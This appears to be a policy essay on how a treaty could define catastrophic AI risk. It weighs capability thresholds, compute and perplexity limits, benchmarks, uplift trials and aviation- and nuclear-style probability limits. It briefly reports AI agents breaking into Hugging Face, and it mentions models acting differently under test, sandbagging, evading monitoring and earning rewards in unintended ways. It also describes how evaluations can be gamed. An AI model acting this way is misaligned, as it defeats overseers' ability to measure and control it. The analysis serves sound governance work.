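OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI will not deploy a model at High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At Critical, it must also have safeguards during development, even for a model it never plans to release. A threshold that applies during development is more useful for an international body, because much of the danger can come before release.

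OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High for cyber capability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company "cannot rule out" that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded after more tests that the model did meet the Critical threshold. If the company had waited for that conclusion, it might have started these precautions 25 days later.

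A treaty could use the same rule and require the developer to show that a model is below the threshold. This would produce more false alarms as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached its own research threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like.

The wording of three current thresholds varies a good deal:

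| | Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons | OpenAI, Critical cyber capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Make or obtain a weapon, and use it | Design and use a new weapon, from start to finish | Find and exploit unknown software flaws, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack |
| Who | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | The model, without human intervention or from a high-level goal |
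| Level | "Significantly help" | Replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists | Flaws of all severity levels in "many" well-defended systems |
| Baseline | None stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | None stated |
| Harm | "Catastrophic damages" | Comparable to Covid-19 or worse | None stated in the threshold |

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons comes closest to the strong version above, although it doesn't specify a success rate. OpenAI's specifies a clear actor, but a developer and an inspector could disagree about how many systems are "many". OpenAI does quantify its threshold for AI self-improvement, which is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

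Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the 2025 assessment, Stelling and colleagues found that it was the only company to cover all four domains they looked for: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. It also did better than most at linking each threshold to a level of security for the model's weights. But it tied the thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase, and it set no acceptance criteria for misalignment, explaining that those thresholds were exploratory.

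### The European route

The EU's AI Act starts with a much broader test. A general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This definition doesn't specify a task, user or harm. The most advanced model would therefore always qualify, even if it were harmless, and a dangerous model could fall behind the frontier while remaining just as dangerous. The test works well for deciding which models a regulator should look at, but it would be a poor reason for stopping one. The Act supplements it with a compute threshold and a power for the European Commission to designate models.

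The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, calls for finer thresholds. For each systemic risk they identify, signatories must set measurable risk tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities", including at least one that the model has not reached. The tiers may also take account of a model's propensities and of risk estimates. Signatories have to use tiers for four risks that the Code specifies, which are much the same as the four domains above but with loss of control in place of automated AI research. For other risks, they may choose different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

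The rule about an unreached tier is the Code's best idea for a treaty drafter. It requires a developer to write down the next threshold before a model crosses it, while the developer has no finished product to defend. The weak threshold at the start of this section would probably fail the requirement to be measurable.

But each developer still sets its own tiers. Two signatories could set very different tiers for the same danger and both comply with the Code's wording, unless the EU's AI Office objected. An international body could not treat them equally on that basis, so a treaty would need common tiers.

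Some companies have also written a second set of documents to meet legal requirements. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code, and kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its policy for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats, and addresses SB 53's definition in separate compliance documents. A drafter who borrows a company's threshold should check which meaning of "catastrophic" it is based on.

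### Why capability is only a proxy

The risk a model poses depends on its capabilities, who can use it, what they want and how good the defences are. Suppose attackers attempt a crime 1,000 times a year, and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. A new model would raise the success rate to one in 100. If everyone can use it freely, the expected number of successes rises from 1 to 10. If safeguards keep the same model out of 95 per cent of the attempts, and those attackers fall back on their old methods, the expected number rises only to 1.45 (50 × 0.01 + 950 × 0.001).

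In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the non-profit evaluator METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research. METR described that threshold as an early warning, which is probably the best way to treat capability thresholds in general.

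The example also suggests why a regulator should start with capability anyway. If someone steals the model's weights and publishes them, the expected number of crimes rises from 1.45 to 10, even though the model hasn't changed. Safeguards can fail suddenly, and inspectors can't measure the intentions of everyone who might misuse the model, but testers can look for the capability before release. The regulator can then use a capability threshold to require the developer to show that access controls and defences are good enough, rather than treat the model as a catastrophe in itself. Because defences improve, the regulator would need to review its thresholds and raise some of them.

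Lists of capabilities also leave out dangers that nobody has thought of. Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, named and measurable threats. OpenAI handles persuasion outside the framework, and in 2025 it was still developing threat models for nuclear and radiological risks. Stelling and colleagues found that no company they assessed had committed to a process for discovering new categories of risk, and all scored between 0 and 10 per cent on this criterion.

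A broad threshold can cover part of this gap. Anthropic says it monitors automated AI research partly because faster progress could make all the other threats on its list, "and more", develop very quickly. The EU's test is broader still, since it covers every leading model whatever its particular abilities. States are unlikely to let an international body suspend a model for a danger their treaty never mentioned, but they might well let it examine the model and propose adding the danger to the list.

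The hardest objection is that capability thresholds ignore a model's disposition, meaning what it tends to do. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company had not yet rated any model as Critical for cyber capability, and Astra was not involved. The agents needed considerable skill, but many people have the skill to break into a computer system and don't. A threshold for hacking ability would treat a reliable model and an unruly one alike. OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. In August it slowed its training of new models, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called for an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", with stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. By late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should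 have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for its results. That requirement would apply whether or not the model had reached a capability threshold.

One answer is to assume the worst about a model's disposition. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems covers models that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly commit sabotage "if directed toward this goal". Nobody has to show that the model would do so. The threshold therefore covers well-behaved models too, but the developer has to explain why a model with the means and the opportunity would not misuse them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) devotes dozens of pages to that kind of argument, including a claim that severe misalignment the company has failed to detect is "very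 unlikely". That claim rests partly on the company's experience with earlier models. An inspector can question such reasoning but can't repeat it as they could repeat a test of whether 10 teams out of 40 succeed.

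## Measuring capability in a way outsiders can check

An inspector who wanted to repeat a test on 40 teams of biology graduates would need a laboratory, several months and enough volunteers. Counting the chips in a data centre is much quicker, but gives almost no information about how much an AI system could help someone work with pathogens. Measuring capability is difficult mostly because the figures that are easiest to check are also the least direct measures of the danger.

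### Training compute

A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 9 × 10^25 operations (6 × 5 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^13), slightly below the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53.

An outsider can check the amount of computation used in training without seeing the model. If one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10^26 operations would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days, and a cluster of that size would show up in sales records and electricity bills. Computation is also the earliest measure available, because the developer has to plan the run and an agency can therefore know before training starts that a model will cross the threshold.

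These are good reasons to make compute the main threshold. The usual objection is that it catches harmless models and misses risky ones, and the second part of that objection became much more serious in December 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports a statement by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, many of them far fewer. Some were the most capable models in the world at release. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning and later fine-tuning towards a model's compute total. If McCandlish's figures include those too, the law's definition of a frontier model leaves out most of a leading developer's recent models.

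Lowering the compute threshold would help only for a while. As the research group Epoch AI explains, better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. If efficiency triples every year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. An agency could keep lowering the threshold to match, but each lower threshold would cover more developers with harmless models.

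Staying just under a compute limit is also easy, because the developer chooses the size of the run. It can train on slightly less text, or stop at 9 × 10^25 and call any further training a separate project. It can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which gives the small model much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. A drafter can close the last two loopholes by also counting all the compute used to train the earlier models that a model was built from or whose answers it was trained on.

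Counting by developer would go further. With 100,000 of the chips above, a company could perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations a year, enough for a dozen runs that each stay below 10^26. A yearly total would include all of them, along with the experiments the company uses to learn how to train better models. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), prefers caps on compute to limits on what models can do, partly because a company barred from training a stronger model can still accumulate better methods and use them all as soon as the limit ends.

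This is a good argument for using compute to slow development, but a weaker one for using compute to define catastrophic risk, because a court or a foreign government would want to know what the model could do.

### Pretraining loss and the proposal for common limits

A measure of what the computing power produced would account for better software. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use one such measure, perplexity, to compare their models and set shared safety standards.

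Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and notes the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The tester does the same for every token in a long text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. This average is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a 37 per cent chance would have a loss of 0.99 (−ln 0.37), about what OpenAI reported for GPT-3.5. At 50 per cent the loss would be 0.69.

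OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on internal code that it had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for METR, that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. The step from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the recent rate, compared with almost three years at the old rate.

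Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the tools that now monitor models by reading their written reasoning. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. A treaty would need that number and a test for whether developers had reached the milestone.

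Unlike the companies' lists of dangerous capabilities, a limit on loss also covers abilities nobody has thought of. But a government can't tell from the limit which harm it is supposed to prevent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A state that had to halt a valuable project at a loss of 0.70 would ask why the limit was not 0.69.

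### Kaplan's three objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected to basing a limit on loss.

Kaplan's first objection was that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. To show how much this matters, he compared the published losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. The losses below are approximate, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures for o3 and GPT-4.5.

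| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 and o3 show a worse problem for anyone drafting a loss limit, because a limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although they came out almost three years apart, so a limit near GPT-4's level would have done little to slow OpenAI's progress over most of that time.

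Kaplan also objected that developers could manipulate the figure. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he argued that changes to the training method could worsen a model's loss at almost no cost and without making the model weaker. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could be brilliant at everything else.

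A developer could do the same thing more discreetly. Suppose it trains a model to assign a probability of one in a million to a harmless pattern that makes up one token in every 200. Each of those tokens then adds 13.8 (−ln 0.000001) to the sum, and the average loss rises by about 0.07. A model with a true loss of 0.69, inside Pachocki's window, would score 0.76 and look like an existing model. An inspector could catch this crude version by looking for tokens with extremely low probabilities, but would probably miss some subtler versions.

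Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is still harder to game than the alternatives, as long as the developer is not deliberately sabotaging its score on a particular text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider it less gameable than a rule under which developers write a convincing safety case, because it at least involves a concrete number.

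The third objection is that a treaty limiting only pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. A model that learns from rewards can learn to earn them in ways its developer did not intend. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. This is the most serious objection to such a treaty, because a developer could obey the limit completely and still make the world less safe. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

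### How much a limit on loss would slow progress

Ivanov estimated how much progress a limit on loss would not prevent. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and calculated the loss of the base model behind each one. He fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's public capability index from that loss and the release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so capability at a fixed loss rose 52 per cent as fast as the open-weight frontier (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 to 75 per cent).

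If the same held for closed models, a limit on loss would roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts whether the result transfers, especially if a limit left later training as the main way to improve, because companies would then put more into it. Halving is therefore closer to an upper bound on the limit's effect than to a forecast. Larsen and colleagues conclude that a perplexity limit would be good but that other ways of slowing development would be better, and that the best regime might combine it with other measures.

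### Making loss comparable

A foreign inspector could not currently use the published figures. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so Kaplan's curve and Pachocki's are not on the same scale. The Rupture Brief found no mention of an outside verifier in Pachocki's essay or in the one that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published a week later.

Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 100 for each. If one model divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to any limit. Defenders of the proposal replied, correctly, that this is easy to fix, because the tester can divide by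 the number of characters instead.

An international body could fix both problems by keeping its own secret test text. Ivanov has done something similar for open-weight models. He used only text newer than the models' training data, adjusted for differences in tokens, and got much the same answer with web pages as with code. For a closed model, an inspector would need to run the base model on the developer's premises, which is intrusive but much quicker than a laboratory trial.

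*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the more accurate of two models does not always have the lower loss. For example, on questions with two possible answers, one model might always give the correct answer a 55 per cent chance. The answer it rates more likely is then right every time, and its loss is 0.60. Another might give the correct answer a 99 per cent chance on four questions out of five and a 40 per cent chance on the fifth. The answer it rates more likely is right only 80 per cent of the time, but its loss is 0.19. A body that cares about what a model can do will therefore also want to test it directly on the relevant tasks.

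### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers can mark consistently. If the tasks are public, anyone with access to a model can run them and compare results. Kaplan's index combines many benchmarks, but outsiders can't repeat it. According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's public method and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not comparable with the public ones. In December's exchange, both companies therefore used measures based on private material, the first on its code and the second largely on its tests.

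Kaplan's partial answer is to track, in addition to loss, a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also suggests independent testers and evaluators who work inside the companies. A treaty could give them a right of access.

A threshold based on a single benchmark would not stay useful for long. The newsletter Understanding AI traces scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25 per cent. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. The practical maximum is about 93 per cent because roughly 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors. Companies have since stopped reporting their MMLU scores. An agency that relied on the test would have been unable to tell leading models apart within about five years.

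Scores below the maximum are easier to rank than to interpret. A rise from 40 to 50 per cent may matter far more than one from 50 to 60 if the first lets an attacker carry out a task that was previously too difficult. Drafters should therefore base a threshold on what a model with that score can do.

### Why a failed test is better evidence than a passed one

People who test AI models for dangerous abilities usually set tasks that are easier or safer than the real thing, such as answering questions about viruses instead of growing one. A model that fails these tasks almost certainly can't do the real thing, but one that passes may still fail at every later step of the real task.

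Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that 95 per cent of the dangerous models and 40 per cent of the harmless ones pass a test. Before the test, a model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. That chance falls to 0.9 per cent (5 ÷ 545) if the model fails and rises to 21 per cent (95 ÷ 455) if it passes. An agency could reasonably clear a model that fails, but it should treat a pass as a reason to run a harder test.

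How much reassurance a failed test gives depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. Suppose careless testing lowers the pass rates to 50 per cent for dangerous models and 20 per cent for harmless ones. A model that fails then still has a 6.5 per cent chance of being dangerous (50 ÷ 770), so the agency has learned very little.

Weak elicitation is probably the easiest way to game a capability test, because it looks like ordinary testing. The developer can withhold software tools that a real attacker would use, allow only one attempt at each task, or leave the safeguards on, so that the model refuses dangerous questions it could answer. If a model succeeds at a hacking task 5 per cent of the time, one attempt will usually fail, but an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^50).

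A treaty can set minimum conditions for testing, such as a version of the model without safeguards, a standard set of tools and a stated number of attempts. It could also require developers to put as much effort into testing dangerous tasks as they put into the benchmarks they advertise. If a company spends heavily on a record score in mathematics but runs the pathogen test only once, an inspector has good reason to reject the pathogen result.

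Developers want low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, so they could train a model to fail the known questions while leaving the underlying ability almost intact. Keeping the questions secret makes this harder, and so does letting inspectors briefly retrain the model to see whether the ability comes back. Models sometimes also perform differently when they detect a test.

A developer that chooses its own tests may not need any of these tricks. A company with ten reasonable tests of cyber ability can report only the three on which its model did worst. The agency should choose the tests itself and not announce all of them beforehand. It will also need harder tests as models improve, because a test that every model passes can no longer provide evidence that a model lacks the ability being tested.

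### Trials with people

Uplift trials measure the danger most directly, because they test what people achieve with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the largest recent one. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices worked on laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models.

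Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The gap was widest on the task of growing cells, where 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the group without AI. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

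These models would have fallen clearly below a threshold like the strong one in the previous section, which required a 25 per cent success rate and three times the baseline. The trial provides useful evidence about models from mid-2025, but its results appeared in February 2026, after developers had released better ones. An agency with a few weeks to decide on a new model could not wait for a trial like this.

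The choice of task can also change the result. In May 2025, Anthropic reported a smaller trial that gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent on average, compared with 25 per cent for plans written using only the internet. The two trials' results are compatible because a model may help much more with planning than with handling cells. But a developer that wanted a low result would choose to test laboratory work, while a government that wanted to stop a foreign rival would choose to test written plans.

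A developer can also keep the trial small. If three of ten people succeed with the model and one of ten without it, the success rate has tripled, but chance could easily produce that gap, so the developer could truthfully report that it found no statistically significant uplift. A treaty should instead require the trial to be large enough to rule out uplift above the threshold. A small trial would then count against the developer, because its wide margin of error would include uplift above that level.

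Developers can also game the results through their choice of participants, time limits and comparison group. Novices who have never used the model will get less from it than people with a week's training, and unusually skilled people in the comparison group will make the model look less useful. The agency can prevent much of this by approving the design before anyone knows the results and sending its own observers.

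States could interfere with any of these tests, and they have more ways to do it than companies do. A government could give inspectors a weaker version of a model, limit their access on grounds of national security, or move its most capable models into a military programme that the treaty doesn't cover. Inspectors can check for the first by computing a short digital fingerprint of the model's weights at the start of testing and comparing it with the fingerprint of the model in use. Preventing the other two depends on the treaty's terms.

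## Defining it by probability and severity

A test of a model's abilities does not measure its users' intentions or the defences against them. A probability-based definition accounts for both because it limits the likelihood of the harm itself. It also allows a regulator to set the same limit for different dangers, stated in deaths and likelihood. Koessler and colleagues point out that a regulator that sets separate capability thresholds for hacking and for biology may unintentionally accept far more risk from one than from the other.

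### Writing the limit

The basic form of a risk threshold needs a size of harm S, a period T and a probability p:

> The probability of harm of at least S during T must not exceed p.

If S is 1,000 deaths, T is one year and p is 1 in 10,000, a developer may not release a system that has a 1 in 5,000 chance of killing 1,000 or more people in a year.

The marginal form limits only what one model adds:

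> The probability of that harm with the model, minus the probability without it, must not exceed d.

Measuring the increase in risk that a model causes suits dangers that already exist. Criminals were breaking into computers long before frontier models, so it would be odd to hold a developer responsible for the whole risk of cyberattacks. If the danger comes only from the model in question, the probability without it is zero, and the increase equals the total risk. Koessler and colleagues would state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

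A developer can weaken either form without changing S, p or d by choosing a convenient period, baseline or scope. The treaty therefore has to specify the period, baseline and scope.

A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year allows a risk of about 1 in 1,000 over a decade. A limit of 1 in 10,000 a month allows about 1 in 830 over a single year. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period might fit companies' yearly planning, but a group could need several years to build a biological weapon. If the limit covers only harm that occurs within the year, the AI developer can leave an attack with that weapon out of its estimate. A drafter can prevent this by making the limit cover all the harm that would result from a year's use of the model, whenever it occurs.

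Yearly averages can also hide short periods of high risk. Suppose a developer tests a model without safeguards for one week, with a 1 in 20,000 chance of disaster. The test stays within a yearly limit of 1 in 10,000, but the risk during that week is equivalent to about 1 in 385 a year. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, expects operators to justify such periods separately, without relying only on averages or on how short the period is. It also warns inspectors to watch for operators who keep extending these periods.

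Choosing a baseline causes more trouble. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers compare their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models or their competitors' models. If the baseline moves with each new model, small increases can add up, as they can with capability thresholds. Suppose the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack is 3 per cent, and each new model may add up to 1 percentage point to the risk at the time of its release. If ten successive models each add 0.9 points, the chance reaches 12 per cent even though every developer has complied. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

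Fixing the baseline at 3 per cent would stop the rise, but it would turn the marginal limit into a cap on the total, which early developers would use up. The second model would take the total to 4.8 per cent, 1.8 points above the baseline, so it would fail even though it added no more than the first. Letting developers include their competitors' expected models in the baseline would be worse. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

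The scope of a risk limit is which harms it counts and where. US regulators of space launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast, but later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. If an AI treaty set separate limits for biology, hacking and loss of control, a developer could stay just under each one and still create almost three times the risk that any single limit allows. A treaty should also count harm anywhere in the world, since a model's users and their victims can be in any country. It would probably exclude indirect effects, such as harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

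### Precedents in aviation and nuclear power

US aviation rules require any catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), puts this at about one in a billion per flight-hour or less.

British regulators derived the figure while working on Concorde. They started from a rate of about one severe accident per million flight-hours and estimated that a tenth of these accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems. That gave a limit of 1 in 10 million per flight-hour for all such failures together. Adding up every possible failure was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 kinds of catastrophic failure and allowed each a hundredth of the total (10^−7 ÷ 100 = 10^−9). The one-in-a-billion limit therefore applies to each kind of failure, not to the aircraft's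 systems as a whole.

It would be a mistake to copy a limit of one catastrophe per billion hours of use into an AI treaty, because many copies of a model can run at once. If a million copies ran all year, that limit would allow almost nine catastrophes (10^−9 per hour × 8,760 hours × 1,000,000 copies).

British nuclear regulation sets two limits for each risk. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for any member of the public is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. For accidents at a site that would kill 100 or more people, the Office for Nuclear Regulation sets the limits at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year.

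Between the two limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). It has to keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn document from Britain's Health and Safety Executive about sites with major accident hazards, mentions a suggestion that operators might have to spend up to 10 times the value of the benefit.

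Suppose an AI treaty set its two limits at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and a model had a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of causing 1,000 deaths. An extra safeguard would halve that chance for $20 million a year. It would save an average of 0.005 lives a year (1,000 × 1/100,000 × 1/2), worth $50,000 at $10 million a life. With the factor of 10, the developer would have to spend at most $500,000 a year, so it could refuse the safeguard. If the disaster would kill a million people instead, the same safeguard would save an average of five lives a year. The developer would then have to spend up to $500 million a year, so it would have to add the safeguard.

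Koessler and colleagues note that critics find ALARP vague and think it can make regulators too cautious. A government defending its own company could argue for years about what is "reasonably practicable". The middle band would therefore be more useful for ordering extra safeguards than for halting a release.

The regulators use these figures cautiously, which people who cite them as precedents sometimes overlook. The FAA doesn't treat its figure as an accident-rate goal, and meeting it isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. ONR's framework has no legal status of its own. An old plant above the upper limit may keep running if its operator shows that no further improvement is reasonably practicable in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk. A treaty that suspended a model solely because an estimate was over the limit would go further than either regulator.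 Koessler and colleagues also want risk thresholds to inform decisions without settling them while estimates remain unreliable. Under one option they give, crossing the threshold would oblige the company to notify a regulator, who could veto the release.

### Many small disasters or one large one

A limit on the probability of "1,000 or more deaths" does not distinguish between 1,000 deaths and a million. Suppose system A has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of killing 1,000 people, and system B has a 1 in 1,000,000 yearly chance of killing 1,000,000. Under a yearly limit of 1 in 10,000, A fails and B passes easily, although both have an expected toll of one death a year.

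A drafter who worries more about B can lower the permitted probability as the number of deaths rises. All three rules below allow a 1 in 10,000 chance of 1,000 deaths.

| Rule | Limit for 1,000 deaths | System A | Limit for 1,000,000 deaths | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same limit for any toll of 1,000 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 10 times too risky | 1 in 10,000 | Passes |
| Limit falls in proportion to deaths | 1 in 10,000 | 10 times too risky | 1 in 10 million | 10 times too risky |
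| Limit falls with the square of deaths | 1 in 10,000 | 10 times too risky | 1 in 10 billion | 10,000 times too risky |

The second rule treats A and B the same, as comparing their expected deaths would. Under the third rule, a disaster 1,000 times as large must be a million times less likely.

Regulators draw such rules on a graph called an F–N curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows the frequency, F, of accidents that kill N or more people. Each step along either axis multiplies the value by ten. The first rule is a flat line, the second falls one step for every step to the right, and the third falls two.

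A real system could cause disasters of many sizes, so its risk is also a curve, and the system fails wherever that curve rises above the line. Suppose a model has a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of killing 1,000 or more people and a 1 in a million chance of killing a million or more. Under the second rule, it passes at 1,000 deaths but is ten times too risky at a million. Its developer would learn that the rarest scenarios need the most work, which they could not learn from a single figure for expected deaths.

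Britain and the Netherlands have chosen different slopes. The Health and Safety Executive's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site should be intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The later guidance extended this limit with a gentler slope than that of the Dutch nuclear limit, which falls with the square of the number of deaths. For 1,000 deaths, the British limit is 1 in 100,000 a year and the Dutch limit is 1 in a billion.

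Neither regulator designed its line for disasters that kill a million people. If extended that far, the British line would give 1 in 100 million and the Dutch line 1 in 10^15, a figure that nobody could demonstrate for any technology. A drafter who wants the steeper slope should therefore decide at what death toll the line stops.

### Adding up the models

If 100 models each have an independent 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 1 in 1,000 (1 − 0.99999^100). Every developer could meet a per-model limit of 1 in 100,000 while the world faced about a hundred times that risk. The total risk could also grow over time, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after publication. If developers released 100 such models a year and people kept using all of them, the yearly risk after a decade would be about 1 in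 100.

One solution, suggested by the Concorde calculation, is for states to agree on a risk limit for the whole world, such as 1 in 10,000 a year, and then divide it by the number of models they expect to be in use. With 100 models, each could have a risk of at most 1 in a million a year. If the number rose to 1,000, the states would have to lower the limit for each model to 1 in 10 million or accept a higher total.

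A limit for each model also gives companies a reason to split one product into several, each with its own allowance. A limit for each company removes that incentive, but the treaty would have to count companies under common ownership as one, because a company could still set up subsidiaries. A limit for the world alone would be easiest to defend in principle, but if the total were too high, no particular developer would have broken the rule. States probably need the world limit to work out the right number, and company limits to enforce it.

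Equal shares would be wasteful, because most models pose almost no catastrophic risk while a few might need most of the allowance. But dividing it unequally would cause political disputes. For example, if American and Chinese companies used the whole allowance first, a later developer in Brazil could not release a model of the same kind, even if it were just as safe. States could reserve part of the total for newcomers, or reduce every company's share when another joined.

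### The value choices

According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators have chosen an acceptable level of risk by looking at the risks people accept in ordinary life, copying other industries, or comparing costs and benefits. Most seem to have copied other industries, but AI may not resemble any other industry closely enough for that. Shipping regulators used aviation to work out how much benefit should justify one expected death, and they measured the benefit by company revenue. With AI, revenue would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery that anyone can use.

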